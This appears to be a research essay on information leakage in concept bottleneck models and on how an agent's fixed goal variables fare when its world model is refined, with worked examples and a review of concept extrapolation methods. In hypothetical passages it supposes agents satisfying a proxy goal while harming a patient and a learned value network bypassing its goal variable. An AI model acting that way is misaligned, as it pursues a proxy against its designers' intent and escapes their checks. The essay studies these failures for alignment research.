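A concept list is incomplete if it leaves out information in the image about the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of an animal classifier that has no concept for scales and so can't reliably recognize reptiles. The usual fix is a residual or side channel, which passes other features of the image to the answer without requiring them to have a meaning.

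Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add both the concepts and the channel to a network that someone has already trained:

1. For each concept, they collect images with and without it, and find the direction in the network's features that best separates the two groups.
2. They measure how far each new image lies along these directions, and train a simple classifier on the results.
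3. They freeze this concept part and train a residual part on the network's original features to correct the remaining errors. The model adds the outputs of the two parts.

The residual can't alter the concept part, and a user can drop it to see what the concepts alone would have predicted.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez) instead uses a few extra unnamed yes-or-no variables, which the label predictor reads alongside the concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar channel and tests it after deleting most of the concepts. The table shows percent accuracy and recovery, which is the share of the gap to the unrestricted network that the channel closes.

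| Task | Concepts only | With channel | Unrestricted network | Recovery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object | 77.7 | 87.1 | 88.8 | 85% | Yuksekgonul and colleagues |
| 100 kinds of object | 52.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 88% | Yuksekgonul and colleagues |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 58.8 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 92% | Yuksekgonul and colleagues |
| Animals, 9 of 85 concepts | 68.2 | 91.8 | 92.5 | 97% | Marcou and colleagues |
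| Birds, 22 of 112 concepts | 47.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 | 120% | Marcou and colleagues |

The channel recovers most of the lost accuracy in every row. In the last row, the model beat the unrestricted network, perhaps because it also learned from concept labels. In the animal task, a simple classifier that received the true values of all nine concepts reached only 76.2%. Much of the 91.8% must therefore come from information outside the concepts.

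A better set of named concepts can recover some of the lost accuracy without a channel. For the 100 kinds of object, Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced their 170 concepts with 527 defined by verbal descriptions. Accuracy without a channel rose from 52.0% to 60.0%, closing 44% of the gap. Havasi and colleagues suggest inspecting the unnamed variables and moving any that match a human concept onto the list. Marcou and colleagues describe incremental residual concept bottleneck models (2024) as an attempt to do this systematically, by learning residual directions for the missing information and then searching for a concept that fits each one. Of these designs, this one is closest to conservative ontology extension, because it keeps the old concepts on the list and names the new ones.

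Language models seem to need an unrestricted channel too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose internal state is the sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. Without the residual, its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. The developers kept the residual, partly because they didn't know how this drop would grow in larger models.

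Relying on concepts alone can also make a classifier less vulnerable to misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures in which each bird species had its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The unrestricted network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Adding an unrestricted channel could let the background influence the answer again, though this experiment didn't include one.

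### How a score comes to carry extra information

Leakage occurs when a variable carries information beyond the concept it is labelled with, and later parts of the system use that information. Havasi and colleagues explain the mechanism with a classifier whose concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts can't distinguish them. But the concept predictor can score fur slightly above tail when it detects a cat, and tail slightly above fur when it detects a dog. The label predictor can then learn to tell cats from dogs by comparing the two scores.

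An example with invented numbers shows why joint training encourages this. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and the penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

| | Scores for fur and tail | Concept penalty | Answer penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the code | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.040 | 0.693 (a guess between two) | 0.733 |
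| With the code | 0.98 and 0.96, in an order that depends on the animal | 0.061 | Nearly 0 | About 0.06 |

The code raises the concept loss by 0.02 and lowers the answer loss by almost 0.7. Both scores still count as "present", so the measured concept accuracy doesn't change. Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of only 0.01 in their joint model for birds, so such a code would add even less to the total loss there.

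Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage doesn't require joint training. They used handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", but removed every four and five from the data. The true label for both concepts was therefore always "no", which was useless for deciding whether a digit was odd or even. They trained the concept predictor first, without reference to that question, and then trained a label predictor on its scores. The label predictor was right 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

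A score reflects how close an image is to the boundary between "four" and "not four", which depends on the image's general shape. The scores for "four" were correlated with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues' other main experiment bears more directly on adding variables. Three independent quantities are each positive or negative, and the task is to predict whether at least two are positive. They jointly trained a model with concepts for only two of the quantities. They measured its predictions by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The true values of the two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the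 third quantity, with an AUC of about 0.75.

Giving the model a free variable for the missing concept did not fix this. The free variable didn't reliably represent the third quantity, it sometimes contained information about the other two, and the old scores remained impure. Adding a new variable is therefore not enough to keep the old ones pure if they are all trained together.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which parts of a picture influence each concept score. For "leg colour", no method highlighted the bird's leg, and for "wing pattern", the highlighted area covered the whole bird. This happened even when the concept predictor was trained independently of the answer. The labels may be part of the cause. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so the labels don't separate leg colour from the species' other features, and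 a network can infer it from any feature that identifies the species.

Passing only a yes or no for each concept removes most of this information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested concepts that were uninformative by design. Accuracy was high with scores but fell to about 0.5 with yes-or-no values, as it should for uninformative concepts. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together reveal more about an image than one might expect. The restriction also lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. The models with 68.2% and 47.9% in the earlier table are of this type.

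### Measuring leakage

The formal definitions use mutual information, I(A; B), which is the amount that knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ its representation in the network, and Y the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms:

- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), so the representation reveals more about the answer than the concept does.
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), so it reveals more about another concept than the concept does.

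In the example with invented numbers, the true value of "fur" gives 0 bits of information about whether the animal is a cat or a dog, while the score gives 1 bit.

Researchers have to estimate these quantities, which is difficult when a representation consists of many numbers. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested an estimator mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the leakage. The estimates followed the expected trends, but their stability depended on the type of classifier used to make them.

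*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a simpler measure, which compares two linear classifiers, one that predicts the answer from the true concepts and one that predicts it from the network's concepts. If the second performs better, the network's concepts must contain extra information about the answer. The measure repeats this comparison with the first concept, the first two, and so on, rescales the positive differences to run from 0 to 1, and averages them. But if a network recognizes its concepts poorly, it also loses information, which lowers the differences and can hide leakage.

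A low leakage score also doesn't show that the concepts affect the answer. A model could have concepts with no leakage and still compute its answer entirely from its side channel.

### When correcting a concept changes nothing

An intervention test replaces some of a model's concept scores with the true values and records whether its answers improve. In Koh and colleagues' x-ray task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In a joint model that gave the concepts too little weight, corrections made the error slightly worse. Leakage can explain such a result, because overwriting a score also deletes any other information the label predictor was using from it.

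A side channel can make corrections fail in another way. Koh and colleagues warned that a direct path from the image to the answer might contain its own estimate of a concept. If a radiologist changes "bone spur" to absent, the channel may still indicate one, so the grade may stay the same.

Marcou and colleagues tested this on the birds with 22 concepts. When the channel had 20 variables, correcting concepts still improved the answers. When it had 500, and the training included nothing to prevent a bypass, accuracy hardly changed no matter how many concepts they corrected. The concept scores were about equally accurate in both models, so the models differed in how much their answers depended on those scores.

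The design of Yuksekgonul and colleagues behaves differently because it adds the residual to the concept part. Correcting a concept shifts the total by the same amount whatever the residual is, but the shift may be too small to change the prediction. Suppose a positive total means "malignant", and a correction moves the concept part from +1 to −1. The diagnosis changes if the residual is 0 but not if it is 3. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) added such a residual to models that already responded poorly to corrections. Average performance improved slightly, but corrections were no more effective than before.

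Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure dependence on the channel directly. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the proportion of inputs for which the answer stays the same when they replace the channel's contents with something that doesn't depend on the image. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task of adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts contain all the information needed for the answer.

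A model may use an unnecessary channel because its label predictor is too simple. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can express this rule, but the channel can supply "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and a weighted sum of those can. In this case the model lacks a way to combine the old concepts, which designers could add without any new source of information.

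Debot and Marra also point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still take much of its answer from the channel. Intervention tests show that the concepts influence the answer, but they don't rule out other influences.

### Training against these failures

Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy is to include corrections in the training. Alongside the usual penalties, the model receives one for wrong answers given after someone has replaced all its concepts with their true values:

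L_int = average of L(f(g(x | C := c)), y),

where L is the penalty for a wrong answer and C := c means that the concepts take their true values. A model that ignores the corrected concepts must find the same information elsewhere, which is usually harder than reading it where it already is.

He applied this to a model with 22 bird concepts and 500 free variables. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and recognized the concepts almost equally well (AUC 93.7% against 93.9%). It also responded strongly to corrections. On average, the label predictor's five most heavily weighted inputs for a species shared 4.3 with the ordinary bottleneck's top five. Two ordinary bottlenecks with different random starting points shared 4.5, while a model with 500 free variables and no such training shared only 2.0 with the ordinary one.

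Marcou and colleagues combine the same penalty with a channel that reacts to corrections. They represent the concepts and the free variables by a joint normal distribution. If a user changes the concepts' values from their predicted means μ_c to z_c, the means of the free variables move from μ_r to

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c),

where Σ_rc contains the covariances between free variables and concepts, and Σ_cc those among the concepts. With one concept of variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5, raising the concept by 3 raises the free variable by 1.5. An agent that learns it was wrong about an old variable should revise its new variables in much the same way. On the birds with 22 concepts, correcting all of them raised accuracy from 68.2% to over 90%. The penalty had no clear cost: accuracy without it was 64.4% on the birds and 91.9% on the animals, compared with 68.2% and 91.8% with it.

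Debot and Marra instead penalize any difference between the answers with and without the channel. In a task of judging whether a face looks young, this reduced accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the largest weights moved from unnamed variables to concepts such as grey hair. The trade-off was much worse in the digit task for models that could only take weighted sums, which were accurate when they depended on the channel but very inaccurate when they were independent of it.

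Others try to keep the concepts and the channel separate. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) proposed three methods for reducing leakage in models with a residual. Debot and Marra reply that removing all information about the concepts from the channel substantially harms models that use the channel to combine concepts. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids a channel and trains the label predictor to imitate an unrestricted network. This training can teach the predictor to use the concepts better, but it can't supply facts about the image that are missing from the concept scores.

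Researchers disagree about whether to eliminate leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model must get information from somewhere else. He calls leakage benign if it supplies information the concepts lack and keeps the information about each concept where a correction will change it. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that well-controlled task leakage can be useful, but holds that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. Espinosa Zarlenga's case is strong for classifiers, because his model was much more accurate and lost little on the usual measures.

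### What carries over to goal variables

That case is weaker for an agent with a fixed goal. A bird's species doesn't depend on which attributes are listed, so a channel can bring the answer closer to the truth. The agent's utility depends only on its goal variables, so new variables can help it only to predict and plan. The recovery figures above are therefore closer to what designers might gain by letting the agent learn values they left out of its goal, such as avoiding injury to the machine's operator in the earlier example. They don't estimate how much capability an agent with a fixed goal would regain. To teach the agent those values, designers would need labels for the outcomes they prefer, and the goal would no longer be fixed.

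The evidence on joint training applies more directly to agents with goal variables. If designers train a projection map together with a system that benefits from extra information, the goal variable can acquire that information while still passing every accuracy test. Freezing the map prevents further changes, but the experiment with fours and fives shows that a frozen map may already contain unrelated information that nobody trained it to include.

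Leakage also requires a component that learns to exploit it. In a classifier, the label predictor learns to use the difference between scores of 0.98 and 0.96. A hand-written utility function doesn't learn, and if it depends only on whether a score is above one half, it treats the two scores alike. The greater risk is in learned parts of the agent, such as a network that estimates the long-term value of a state. If that network receives the new variables directly, it can bypass the goal variable, as the classifier with 500 free variables bypassed its concepts. Designers could check for this by setting the goal variable to "failed" and seeing whether the estimated value falls as much as the utility function implies.

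Such a check tests the connection between the goal variable and the agent's evaluation, but not between the variable and the world. Koh and colleagues emphasize that their interventions change a concept's value inside the model, not the concept in reality. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) lists a second kind of intervention, in which a user edits the input to change the concept. For a pump, the equivalent would be to switch off the real pump and see whether the variable changes to match.

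An experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga shows why designers would need both tests. He trained a network with the penalty for wrong answers after corrections, but without any penalty for mispredicting concepts. Correcting the network's variables improved its answers, but its concept predictions had an average AUC of only 81%, compared with about 94% for the models trained to recognize the concepts.

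## When a refinement splits an old concept

A goal variable can pass both of those tests and still mislead an agent, because its designers may have defined it before anyone knew that it covers two different things. Once the agent can tell them apart, the variable still has a value in every state, but the designers' reason for caring about it may apply to only one of the two.

### One total, two risks

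Spirtes and Scheines use the example of cholesterol in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Suppose researchers find that people with high total cholesterol get more heart disease, and recommend cholesterol-lowering diets. They don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Diets differ in how much they lower each kind, so experiments with different diets give conflicting results.

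Suppose, with invented numbers, that total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and that the risk of heart disease is 0.1 + 0.001 × (LDL − HDL). A total of 200 then gives a risk of 0.20 if LDL is 150 and HDL is 50, but 0.10 if both are 100. "Set the total to 200" no longer describes a single intervention. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, meaning that the value chosen for the variable does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

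An agent whose goal is to bring a patient's total down to 200 could use either of two drugs:

| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 150 | 70 | 220 | 0.18 |
| Drug that lowers LDL by 20 | 130 | 70 | 200 | 0.16 |
| Drug that lowers HDL by 20 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 0.20 |

The goal variable is still well defined after the discovery, since a projection map only has to add the two kinds together. But the second drug achieves the goal while raising the patient's risk. The split does harm here because the designers used the total as a proxy for heart disease. If the goal variable had been heart disease itself, the same discovery would have helped the agent choose the right drug.

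In Spirtes and Scheines' own version, each kind of cholesterol is either low or high, and the total is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. Heart disease then has probability 0.1 if HDL is the high one and 0.8 if LDL is. Their figures imply a rate of about 0.61 among people observed to have a medium total, because high LDL is more often the reason for it. An agent that knew only the total might therefore predict 0.61 for a patient whose total it set to medium, when the true probability would be 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which kind was high.

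They consider several honest answers about what setting the total to medium would do: report the whole range of effects, average over the underlying variables with prior probabilities, or reply "can't tell". Presenting one possible effect as the only one is misleading, but a randomized trial would give that impression because its results would not show that they depended on how the total was changed. An agent that always lowers cholesterol with the same drug could likewise run many careful experiments without noticing that its variable has two parts.

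The old model can also be wrong about side effects. In the example, high HDL also raises the probability of a separate disease from 0.2 to 0.9. A standard algorithm that assumes unambiguous manipulations would output that changing total cholesterol has no effect on this disease. A version that allows for ambiguous manipulations would return "can't tell".

Some splits are harmless. Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers so that heart disease has probability 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when total cholesterol is low, medium or high, regardless of which kind of cholesterol produces that total. Setting the total to medium then always gives a probability of 0.3, so they call the effect determinate. The effect on the separate disease is still indeterminate, because that disease depends on HDL alone. Whether a split matters therefore depends on which consequences the designers care about, and that can't be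 determined from the old variable alone.

Causal inference usually assumes that variables are never independent merely because the numbers happen to cancel. That assumption rules out the harmless case, so Spirtes and Scheines have to relax it. Examples from physics suggest that harmless splits are nevertheless common. For instance, the pressure of an ideal gas in a sealed container depends on its temperature, not on which molecules are moving fastest.

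### When the facts don't decide

If the designers knew more about cholesterol, they would know which kind to lower. In other cases, everyone may know the facts and still not know how to apply the old concept. Arbital's example is the diamond maximizer after it has discovered neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, which make it heavier. The agent can describe this difference completely, but its old model doesn't specify whether a diamond made of carbon-14 should count. The projection map that ignored neutrons would include it, while a map that required six neutrons would exclude it.

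Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense that its welfare matters as a person's does. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how to value a creature with only some of them. A chimpanzee has a smaller frontal cortex than a human and no recursive language, but it can plan, and Arbital supposes that it has empathy. A programmer who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities implicitly decides whether chimpanzees are included, perhaps without realizing that this is a moral choice. Arbital suggests that a formal rule might carry the concept over to the clear cases, such as carbon-12, and identify the borderline ones so that the agent can ask about them.

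A split creates borderline cases when features that used to occur together no longer do. In an invented example, a factory sorts "rubes", which are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and don't glow, from "bleggs", which are furry blue eggs that contain vanadium and glow in the dark. As long as these features always occur together, an agent that knew only about colour can learn the others without any doubt about what a rube is. Armstrong, in *"Generalised" models*, then introduces a furry red egg that contains vanadium and doesn't glow. It is a rube by colour but a blegg by shape, texture and content, so the old concept has more than one natural extension and splinters.

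Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that researchers have wrongly treated such cases as a single problem when they need different solutions. He distinguishes changes in granularity, where a model describes the same surroundings in more or less detail, from changes in context, where the level of detail stays the same but the situation differs. For example, a pointing finger can be neutral in one culture and very insulting in another. A change in granularity may simply reduce an old concept to new ones. It may also involve multiple realizability, where several finer-level arrangements produce the same thing at the coarser level, or incommensurability, where the two levels lack a common measure. Pärnpuu also considers goals that turn out to have no object, such as finding a sister who doesn't exist.

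Cholesterol and carbon are both cases of multiple realizability, since several combinations of LDL and HDL give the same total and several isotopes behave as carbon. But a doctor can resolve the cholesterol case with evidence about heart disease, whereas no measurement of carbon-14 would show whether the designers should want it. The classification helps identify how the old and new concepts are related, but designers also have to ask why they wanted the old one.

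### What a word refers to when its theory changes

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether a term can keep its meaning when the theory around it changes. Their answers have different consequences for an agent that keeps its goal variables and replaces the rest of its model.

Paul Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn held that a term's meaning depends on the theory in which it occurs. Feyerabend discussed impetus, the inner force that medieval physicists thought kept a thrown stone moving. Its size can be calculated like that of Newtonian momentum, by multiplying mass by velocity. But in Newton's theory steady motion needs no force, so nothing in the theory is what medieval physicists meant by impetus. Kuhn made a similar point about mass, which is conserved in Newton's physics but convertible with energy in Einstein's.

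If every law that contains a term helps determine what the term means, a useful extension can't leave the meanings of the old variables unchanged, because it adds laws that connect them to new ones. A map between the two ontologies could still preserve which states the agent treats as equivalent, but it would attach an old label to a new concept.

This strong version seems to imply too much. On it, a repair robot that learned that damp causes wiring faults would no longer mean the same thing by "wiring fault", so it could never discover anything about the faults it was built to repair. A weaker version, in which only some laws help to fix a term's meaning, is more plausible. Designers would then have to identify those laws and check whether the new theory keeps them. The new theory does not keep the ones for impetus, so an agent with the goal of increasing impetus would need a new goal even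 though it could still compute the number.

Hilary Putnam argued that a term can refer to the same thing before and after a change of theory. Nobody in 1750 knew the chemical composition of water, but on Putnam's view the word "water" already referred to H₂O, because speakers used it for whatever was the same liquid as the one in their lakes and rivers. A different liquid with the same taste and appearance would not have been water, even though no one at the time could have told the two apart.

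This is encouraging for fixed goals. Designers could attach a goal to samples and let the agent discover what the samples have in common, which could even correct a mistake in the designers' description. Armstrong hopes for something similar in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. If an agent learns from videos of happy people, the explanation that fits its rewards best is that the videos themselves matter. But he believes an agent with a good world model could find "real people being happy" almost as easily, and far more easily than an irrelevant explanation involving stock prices. He says he hasn't proved this.

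However, samples don't determine which similarity counts. About 99% of natural carbon is carbon-12, so a designer who points at a diamond and says "more of this" might mean atoms with the same number of protons, or atoms with the same number of protons and neutrons. Putnam discussed jade, a name people applied to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, before chemists could distinguish them. The samples had no single hidden nature, and "jade" went on referring to both minerals. Putnam's account also suits chemical substances better than goals such as "failure" or "person", whose instances may share no underlying structure.

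Hartry Field proposed that a term can refer partly to each of two things. Relativity distinguishes an object's rest mass, which is the same for every observer, from its relativistic mass, which increases with speed. Some of Newton's statements about mass are true of one and some of the other, so Field concluded that Newton's word partially denoted both. On his account, a statement using the word is true if it holds for both quantities, false if it holds for neither, and otherwise has no definite truth value.

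Suppose an agent must keep the mass of a spacecraft below 1,100 kilograms. The spacecraft has a rest mass of 1,000 kilograms and travels at 60% of the speed of light, so its relativistic mass is 1,250 kilograms. "Its mass is at least 1,000 kilograms" is true whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass, but whether the agent has achieved its goal is indeterminate. At the speed of an airliner, the two masses differ by less than one part in a trillion, so the same goal would be usable for aircraft. On Field's account, a goal can be definite in the situations its designers knew and become indefinite only in new ones. The account also implies that the agent should have two utility functions, but it includes no rule for choosing between them when they disagree.

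Friedrich Waismann thought that most everyday concepts have open texture, meaning that nothing settles in advance how they apply to cases no one has foreseen. One of his examples was an animal that looks and behaves like a cat but grows to a gigantic size. No rule for using "cat" covers it, and a longer definition would still leave stranger cases uncovered. If "person" has open texture, the designers had no complete concept for an extension to preserve. Any answer about whether chimpanzees are persons then adds to the goal, and if the designers freeze the variable, the existing classifier determines what is added.

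None of these accounts fits every goal variable. Putnam's explains carbon well except for its isotopes, Field's suits mass, and Waismann's seems to fit persons best. Designers who want a goal to survive a refinement would do well to choose variables that fit Putnam's account, but most human values probably fit Waismann's better.

### Indifference, questions and caution

The simplest response to a split is to keep the coarse variable and accept that the agent is indifferent to distinctions within it. A projection map already has this effect. This works well when the split doesn't affect anything the designers want, and does little harm when they care only slightly about the difference. But an indifferent agent will choose between the options on other grounds. The agent in the cholesterol example will use the cheaper drug on every patient, even if that drug lowers HDL.

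Indifference also doesn't determine how to handle cases at the edge of the variable. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, a post by the company Aligned AI, asks what a system trained on adults should do when it meets a child. If the system prescribes medicine or rescues people from disasters, it has to treat the child as a person or not, and the coarse variable will classify the child one way or the other, whether or not anyone intended that result.

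Another response is to let the designers decide. The agent can learn about its goal in general, as well as the case in question, from a single answer. If the designers say that carbon-14 counts, the agent can apply that answer to every isotope question of the same kind. This works well when the designers have a preference they failed to specify.

Asking people for their preference works less well when they have none. Armstrong's slides give the example of a Croatian communist in the 1980s who was also a Yugoslav nationalist. This person could have strong loyalties to both Croatia and Yugoslavia without ever having to rank them, but the two conflicted after Yugoslavia broke up. If asked for a ranking in 1985, the person would have given one, but might have invented it on the spot. The slides also list the concerns of Warwick, an English nobleman, which include feudal duty, the harvest and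 the struggle between York and Lancaster. Several of these have no obvious counterpart today, and a modern agent bound by his answers would have to guess what he would have said about a world he couldn't imagine.

The Alignment Forum post *reward splintering for ai design* suggests using people's preferences about how to extend their preferences, such as consistency, simplicity, respect for the individual and analogy with other values. If these also allow several extensions, perhaps because the answer depends on how someone presents the question, the agent should take a conservative mixture of those extensions and accept that there is nothing further to learn. The agent would check with people at first and continue by itself once the questions became too hard for them.

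An example shows what a conservative mixture could mean. Suppose the diamond maximizer doesn't know whether diamond made from any carbon isotope counts or only diamond made from carbon-12. It can make 100 tonnes of diamond from natural carbon or 120 tonnes from carbon-14.

| Plan | Value if all isotopes count | Value if only carbon-12 counts | Worst case | Average, if each is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
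| Natural carbon | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99.5 |
| Carbon-14 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

An agent that maximizes the worst case will use natural carbon, which is nearly as good as possible under both readings. An agent that maximizes the average will do the same unless it is more than about 83% confident that all isotopes count. Caution works well here because natural carbon loses little under either reading.

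The worst-case rule becomes useless if the agent admits too many readings. Suppose it adds a third, in which only diamonds that formed underground count. Both plans are then worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The rule can also implicitly settle a moral question. If a rescue robot can save one human or three chimpanzees, saving the human is worth 1 whether or not chimpanzees are persons, while saving the chimpanzees is worth 3 if they are persons and 0 if they aren't. A robot that follows the rule always saves the human, just as it would if it were certain that chimpanzees don't count. That may be the right choice, but the robot makes it because of the rule, not because of any argument about chimpanzees.

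### Noticing a split

An agent can ask a question or act cautiously only if it notices that an old concept has become ambiguous. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) proposes a way to detect missing concepts by looking for contradictions among the known ones.

Their example is a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But a traveller who goes underground gets closer to both, if each distance is measured along the sphere at the traveller's depth. On a globe of radius 1, a point on the equator is about 1.57 from each pole. Halfway from there to the centre, each distance is about 0.79. The traveller has no concept of depth, so cannot reconcile the two trusted measurements.

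Parisini and colleagues look for this pattern in a neural network by comparing the directions that represent known concepts with features that a second network extracts without labels. Two known concepts are "frustrated" if their relation to each other conflicts with their relations to an unlabelled feature, for instance if the two concepts and the feature all oppose one another. A score between 0 and 1 measures the strength of the conflict.

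In 50 simulations each of a flat and a round Earth, the score was significantly higher for the round Earth when it weighted each direction by its relevance to the task (p = 0.005). An ordinary geometric comparison of the same directions showed no significant difference (p = 0.12), so detecting a missing concept may depend on knowing what the concepts are used for.

The measure works only if there are at least two known concepts and the hidden one disturbs the relation between them. If an agent's only relevant variable were total cholesterol, there would be no pair to compare. Parisini and colleagues also report that, in language and vision tasks, adding the missing concept reorganized how the model represented the existing ones. They consider this an improvement because it brought the model's concepts closer to human reasoning, but a fixed goal variable should not change in this way.

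### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong's own proposal is concept extrapolation, extending a concept from an old model or set of situations to a new one. In the AXRP interview, he says that a concept sometimes has only one real successor. Energy after relativity is not exactly the same concept as energy before it, but the two are definitely continuous. Other concepts have several successors, such as the everyday idea of temperature, which led both to a quantity in physics, the rate at which energy changes with entropy, and to the scientific study of how heat and cold feel.

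He gives a moral example as well. The American founders' statement that all men are created equal did not include votes for women, but he thinks the first idea leads fairly directly to the second. He also says on AXRP that no theory guarantees success or failure, and that how well extrapolation works is mainly a question for experiments.

Aligned AI, which Armstrong co-founded, built a simple test called HappyFaces. Each image shows a face with a word written across it:

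1. In the labelled training images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has the word "SAD". The labels fit both the expression and the text.
2. The unlabelled images contain all four combinations, including smiling faces marked "SAD".
3. The program has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for text.
4. A person can then look at one conflicting image and say which classifier was intended.

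The program is not supposed to guess which meaning is right, because the training labels can't show whether someone wanted to recognize emotions or read text. The difficulty depends on the mix rate, the proportion of unlabelled images in which the face and text conflict. A lower rate makes the task harder because the program has less evidence that the two are separate.

The *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* post reports that Aligned AI's method reached an accuracy of 0.925 (1 is perfect) at a mix rate of 10%, and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30%. These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the method would score 0.75 even if both classifiers read only the text. They would get every text question right and half of the expression questions. At a mix rate of 10%, the method closed 70% of the gap between this baseline and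 a perfect score.

A commenter on the post argued that the task is closer to sorting images into groups than to extending a goal. A program could find the four groups of images, use the labels to identify two of them, and assign the other two in both possible ways. Readers also discussed how to stop people from cropping the images so that one classifier sees only faces and the other only words. The same commenter agreed that this would be cheating on a benchmark, but would prefer that a commercial safety system use such knowledge. Aligned AI replied that the test is a toy version of a tool for engineers to find and correct unexpected splits in systems they already monitor. This use is reasonable, but it assumes someone who understands the new distinction is there to choose.

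*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method, ACE, which trains two or more classifiers that all fit the labelled data. For each unlabelled image, ACE calculates how likely the classifiers are to disagree. If one gives "happy" a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.3, the probability that the first labels the image "happy" and the second labels it "sad" is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. ACE picks the images with the highest such probabilities and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently only on those images. Repeating this turns small accidental differences between the classifiers into distinct concepts.

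The designers must give ACE the minimum proportion of images on which the concepts disagree. Daniels and colleagues compared methods on six datasets in which two concepts always coincided during training. With the minimum set to 10%, ACE did better than the others when the true rate of disagreement was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With the minimum set to 50%, it was best at rates of 50% or more and poor below that. One rival method worked best when the concepts disagreed on half the images, and another worked best when they disagreed on all of them.

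Isotopes would be difficult for any of these methods. Only about one carbon atom in a trillion in living things is carbon-14, so an agent could study a lot of carbon without finding an example that separates the two meanings. Aligned AI says it aims to detect a conflict from a single image, or even from one the system only predicts. An agent with a fixed goal would need that ability, because it should recognize the ambiguity while still considering a plan to make carbon-14 diamonds.

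The number of possible meanings is a further difficulty. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes images that show either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could classify the images by the left half of the top digit or by any other fragment. With F features that always coincide in training, there are 2^F − 2 patterns of disagreement, which is 2 for two features and 1,022 for ten. Armstrong's solution uses the new data to identify which features matter. If the program receives many images of a zero above a one, it should separate top from bottom and keep each digit whole.

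ACE tends to place the boundary of a concept where there are few examples, on the assumption that human concepts have gaps between them. This is a good way to find distinctions that occur in the world, but it may not find the ones that matter morally. The gap between living humans and chimpanzees, for example, is wide because the species in between are extinct. A program that drew the boundary of "person" there would be relying on an accident of evolution, and most people would want a better reason for the boundary.

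Image classifiers also test a change of context more than a change of granularity, in Pärnpuu's terms. The word and the expression are both visible in every training image, and only the situations are new. Learning about neutrons, by contrast, gives an agent a feature that its old model could not represent. In the interview, Armstrong places both kinds of change on one continuum, from recognizing a car in a new colour to replacing one's physics. The methods may carry over to changes of granularity, but success with HappyFaces is only weak evidence that they will.

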